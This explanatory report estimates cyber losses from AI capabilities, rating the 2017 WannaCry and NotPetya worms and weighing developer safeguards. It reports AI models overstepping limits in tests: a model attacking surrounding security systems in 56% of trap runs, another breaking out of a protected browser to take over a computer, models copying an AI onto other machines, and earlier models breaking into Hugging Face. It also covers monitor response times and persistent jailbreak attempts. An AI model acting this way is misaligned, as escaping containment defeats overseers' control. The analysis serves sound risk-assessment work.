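To apply a monetary threshold before an attack, a developer needs a way to estimate the loss a model's abilities could cause. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, but its published tiers describe what a model can do and don't put a figure on the damage. A Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public sources or assists with known methods. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws by itself. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

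The simplest loss model multiplies three numbers:

expected loss per year = attempted attacks × chance of success × average loss per success

Palisade Research tested whether two Claude models, released nine months apart, could copy an AI model onto another machine. One succeeded in 6% of attempts and the other in 81%. Suppose criminals attempted 1,000 attacks a year and each success cost the victim $1 million. The expected loss would be $60 million a year at the lower success rate and $810 million at the higher one.

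The calculation is simple, but a capability test supplies only one of its three inputs, the success rate. Palisade's servers had no real defences, so success rates on working networks would be lower. Nobody knows how many more people would attempt attacks if AI made them easy. The average loss per success varied in past events from a few hundred dollars to many thousands of dollars per machine.

An average also doesn't distinguish many small attacks from one very large one. A 1% chance each year of a worm that costs $81 billion has an expected annual loss of $810 million, the same as 810 attacks a year that cost $1 million each. California's threshold applies to a single incident, so the worm would cross it, but none of the smaller attacks would. OpenAI's middle tier is mostly about automating and multiplying familiar attacks. A developer that looked only for single disasters could miss a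 large rise in ordinary crime.

Past losses are an even weaker guide to the damage the most capable models could cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that novel cyber operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". OpenAI therefore expects the effects of the models with the highest rating to be the hardest to predict.

### Rating the two worms the day before release

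The following example rates each attack as a hypothetical planner could have the day before it, on 11 May 2017 for WannaCry and 26 June 2017 for NotPetya. The planner has the finished program, knows how the attackers will deliver it and can scan the internet, but has no inside information about anyone's network.

| Question | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Does it copy itself? | Yes, across local networks and the internet | Yes, across internal networks |
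| Does it check who owns a machine? | No | No |
| Who can stop it? | Anyone who registers the domain in its code | The attackers can stop new deliveries, but nobody can recall copies that are already running |
| Can victims reverse the damage? | From backups | From backups, or by rebuilding |
| How many machines could it infect? | 80,000 to 23 million | 50,000 to 10 million |
| What could it cost? | $40 million to $230 billion | $25 million to $100 billion |

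The last two rows depend on assumptions. For WannaCry, the planner starts with scans that found between 800,000 and 2.3 million exposed machines, and assumes that 10% to 50% of them lack the patch. That gives 80,000 to 1.15 million entry points. Each leads to between one and 20 vulnerable machines, including the exposed one. These figures assume that nothing stops the worm, and registering the domain early could reduce the total to almost nothing.

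For NotPetya, the planner knows that about a million businesses use M.E.Doc and assumes that 1% to 50% have installed the latest update with the backdoor. In the low case, 10,000 businesses lose five machines each. In the high case, 500,000 businesses lose ten machines each, and 100 multinationals lose 50,000 each.

The planner assumes that each infected machine costs between $500 and $10,000. The low figure covers a day's work and a reinstallation, and the high figure is for a machine whose loss stops other people's work for weeks.

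#### How the rating compares with what happened

The answers to the first four questions held up well. Both worms spread to and damaged organisations that nobody is known to have chosen as targets. A stranger stopped WannaCry by registering the domain, but nobody called off NotPetya. A planner could not have known when someone would register the domain, or that a power cut would save Maersk's login records.

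The ranges also contained the outcomes, as far as anyone can tell. WannaCry disrupted about 300,000 machines at an estimated cost of $4 billion. NotPetya infected an unknown number of machines, including at least 85,000 at Merck and Maersk, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. This is unimpressive, because the top of each loss range is thousands of times the bottom. Some of the inputs may also have been wrong. The usual figures for WannaCry imply a loss of $13,000 per machine, above the assumed maximum. Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya affected a little over 2,000 companies, far below the assumed minimum of 10,000, although many victims probably never contacted them.

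The two loss ranges also overlap almost entirely, so the planner could not have used them to tell which worm would cost more. Both ranges include $1 billion, so if a law had required the planner to say whether each worm would exceed that amount, the answer would have been "possibly" for both.

Comparing two designs is more useful. Suppose the attackers had used the M.E.Doc backdoor to wipe only the computers that ran M.E.Doc, without a worm. If each business had one such computer, the same assumptions would give 10,000 to 500,000 machines and a loss of $5 million to $5 billion. The maximum would be one-twentieth of the maximum for NotPetya. This ratio would stay the same if the assumed cost per machine changed, because that cost applies equally to both designs. The comparison does not require an accurate estimate of the total loss. It is the fourth step of the military method, in which planners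 look for a weapon that would do less collateral damage.

#### The rating's blind spot

The questions in the table are easy to choose in hindsight after the 2017 attacks, so other cases are a fairer test of the rating. Stuxnet copied itself but checked for particular industrial equipment before it sabotaged anything. The rating would have correctly suggested that it could spread widely but do little damage beyond its target.

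A planner who knew that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover would hit only one company would have given it a mild rating, and nobody has reported that it used a worm. But it cost £1.9 billion because thousands of businesses depended on that company. The planner would have made a similar mistake with the attack on Viasat, since a count of modems could not show that some of them connected wind turbines. The rating therefore also needs to account for who relies on the machines that stop working, which is the hardest thing for a planner to determine from the program itself.

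### What changes with an AI system

A rating describes one version of a program, and anyone can change a program in minutes. Altered copies of WannaCry with different domains appeared about a day into the outbreak. If someone had removed the domain check, the answer to "Who can stop it?" would have changed from "anyone" to "nobody". A careful planner could tie the rating to one exact file and redo it after every change. That would cover changes made by the planner's own team, but not those made by a stranger who captures the program and reuses it.

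An AI-driven program may also change itself, as the Toronto worm did after failed attacks. A rater should therefore count only limits that the program cannot edit, such as a firewall on a separate machine.

Who can stop an attack also depends on where the model runs. If the attack relies on a model on its developer's servers, the developer can end the attack by closing the attacker's account once someone notices. If copies of an open-weight model run on captured machines, nobody can end it that way. A rating should specify which case applies, which a planner can usually know before release.

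#### Counting reachable machines

Unlike WannaCry's code, an AI system's code does not show which methods the system will use to get into a machine. A rating could therefore count every machine the system can reach, instead of only those with a particular flaw.

Assuming that an AI system could get into every exposed machine makes the estimate higher but also narrower. In the WannaCry illustration, the planner had to guess that 10% to 50% of exposed machines lacked the patch. Without the need for that guess, the range would rise from 80,000 to 23 million machines to between 800,000 and 46 million. The top would be about 58 times the bottom, instead of almost 290 times. No system would succeed everywhere, though, and the Toronto worm took over only 70% of machines that all had planted weaknesses.

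#### Can test results carry over?

Testers can also run the system and watch what it does. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release a model called Astra. After earlier models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, the company built traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its task was very hard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were absent, while Astra never tried.

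The difference is large enough to be informative, but OpenAI warns that the figures apply to the test conditions, not normal use. A result of zero is also weak evidence that rare events won't happen. In Anthropic's review of its own tests, about one run in 23,500 had entered a real organisation's systems. A tester would need about 70,000 runs, all resembling the real situation, to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that rare at least once.

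Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI's governance framework treats the results of a single round of testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because better software around a model can make it more capable. That is sensible, but such results don't give forecasters an upper limit on the damage.

### Rating the worst case or the safeguards

One reply to these objections is to rate an operation by its worst credible outcome. The rater then has to judge only what the system could do, not predict what it will do. OpenAI came close to this on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest rating for cyber capability. It applied stricter monitoring straight away, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating after further tests, in which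 Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

The approach is good for deciding when to be careful but poor for comparing operations. On the assumptions above, both 2017 worms have a worst case of at least $100 billion, as would almost any program that copies itself across the internet. If they all get the highest rating, nobody can use it to choose between them.

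A rater also has to decide which worst case is credible. WannaCry's worst case assumes that nobody would register the domain for days or weeks. Grooten thought any competent person would have expected a researcher to register it quickly. A rater who agreed with him would have given WannaCry a much lower maximum than one who disagreed, even if both had read the same code.

Another approach is to rate the safeguards rather than the damage. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its protections made severe harm sufficiently unlikely, not that the model could do little harm. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups these protections into monitoring, training the model to behave as intended, and security measures that restrict what the model can reach.

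Safeguards are useful to a rater because the operator owns them and can test them. In a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A persistent attacker could still get past Astra's safeguards, since ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once if each had an independent 8.5% chance. OpenAI also monitors conversations and accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder, so the real chance may be much lower.

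Another measurable safeguard is how quickly an operator can stop the system. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it could halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At the rate it first spread through Merck, NotPetya would cause about 3,900 infections in 35 seconds. The Toronto worm, which took days to spread, would hardly have spread in that time.

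The 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the instruction. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors noticing suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, so the two steps could take an hour. By November, its monitors automatically stopped a training job if they detected that the model had reached the internet, which removes the delay in that case. A fair rating would give the whole time from the first suspicious action to the stop.

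A stop command works only on machines that the operator controls. It cannot recall a malicious package that other people's systems have already downloaded, as 15 did in one of the Claude incidents, or a copy of a model on someone else's server. Criminals who use an open-weight model may have no safeguards to rate, so a rater can assess their operations only by the questions about copying, reach and who depends on the victims.
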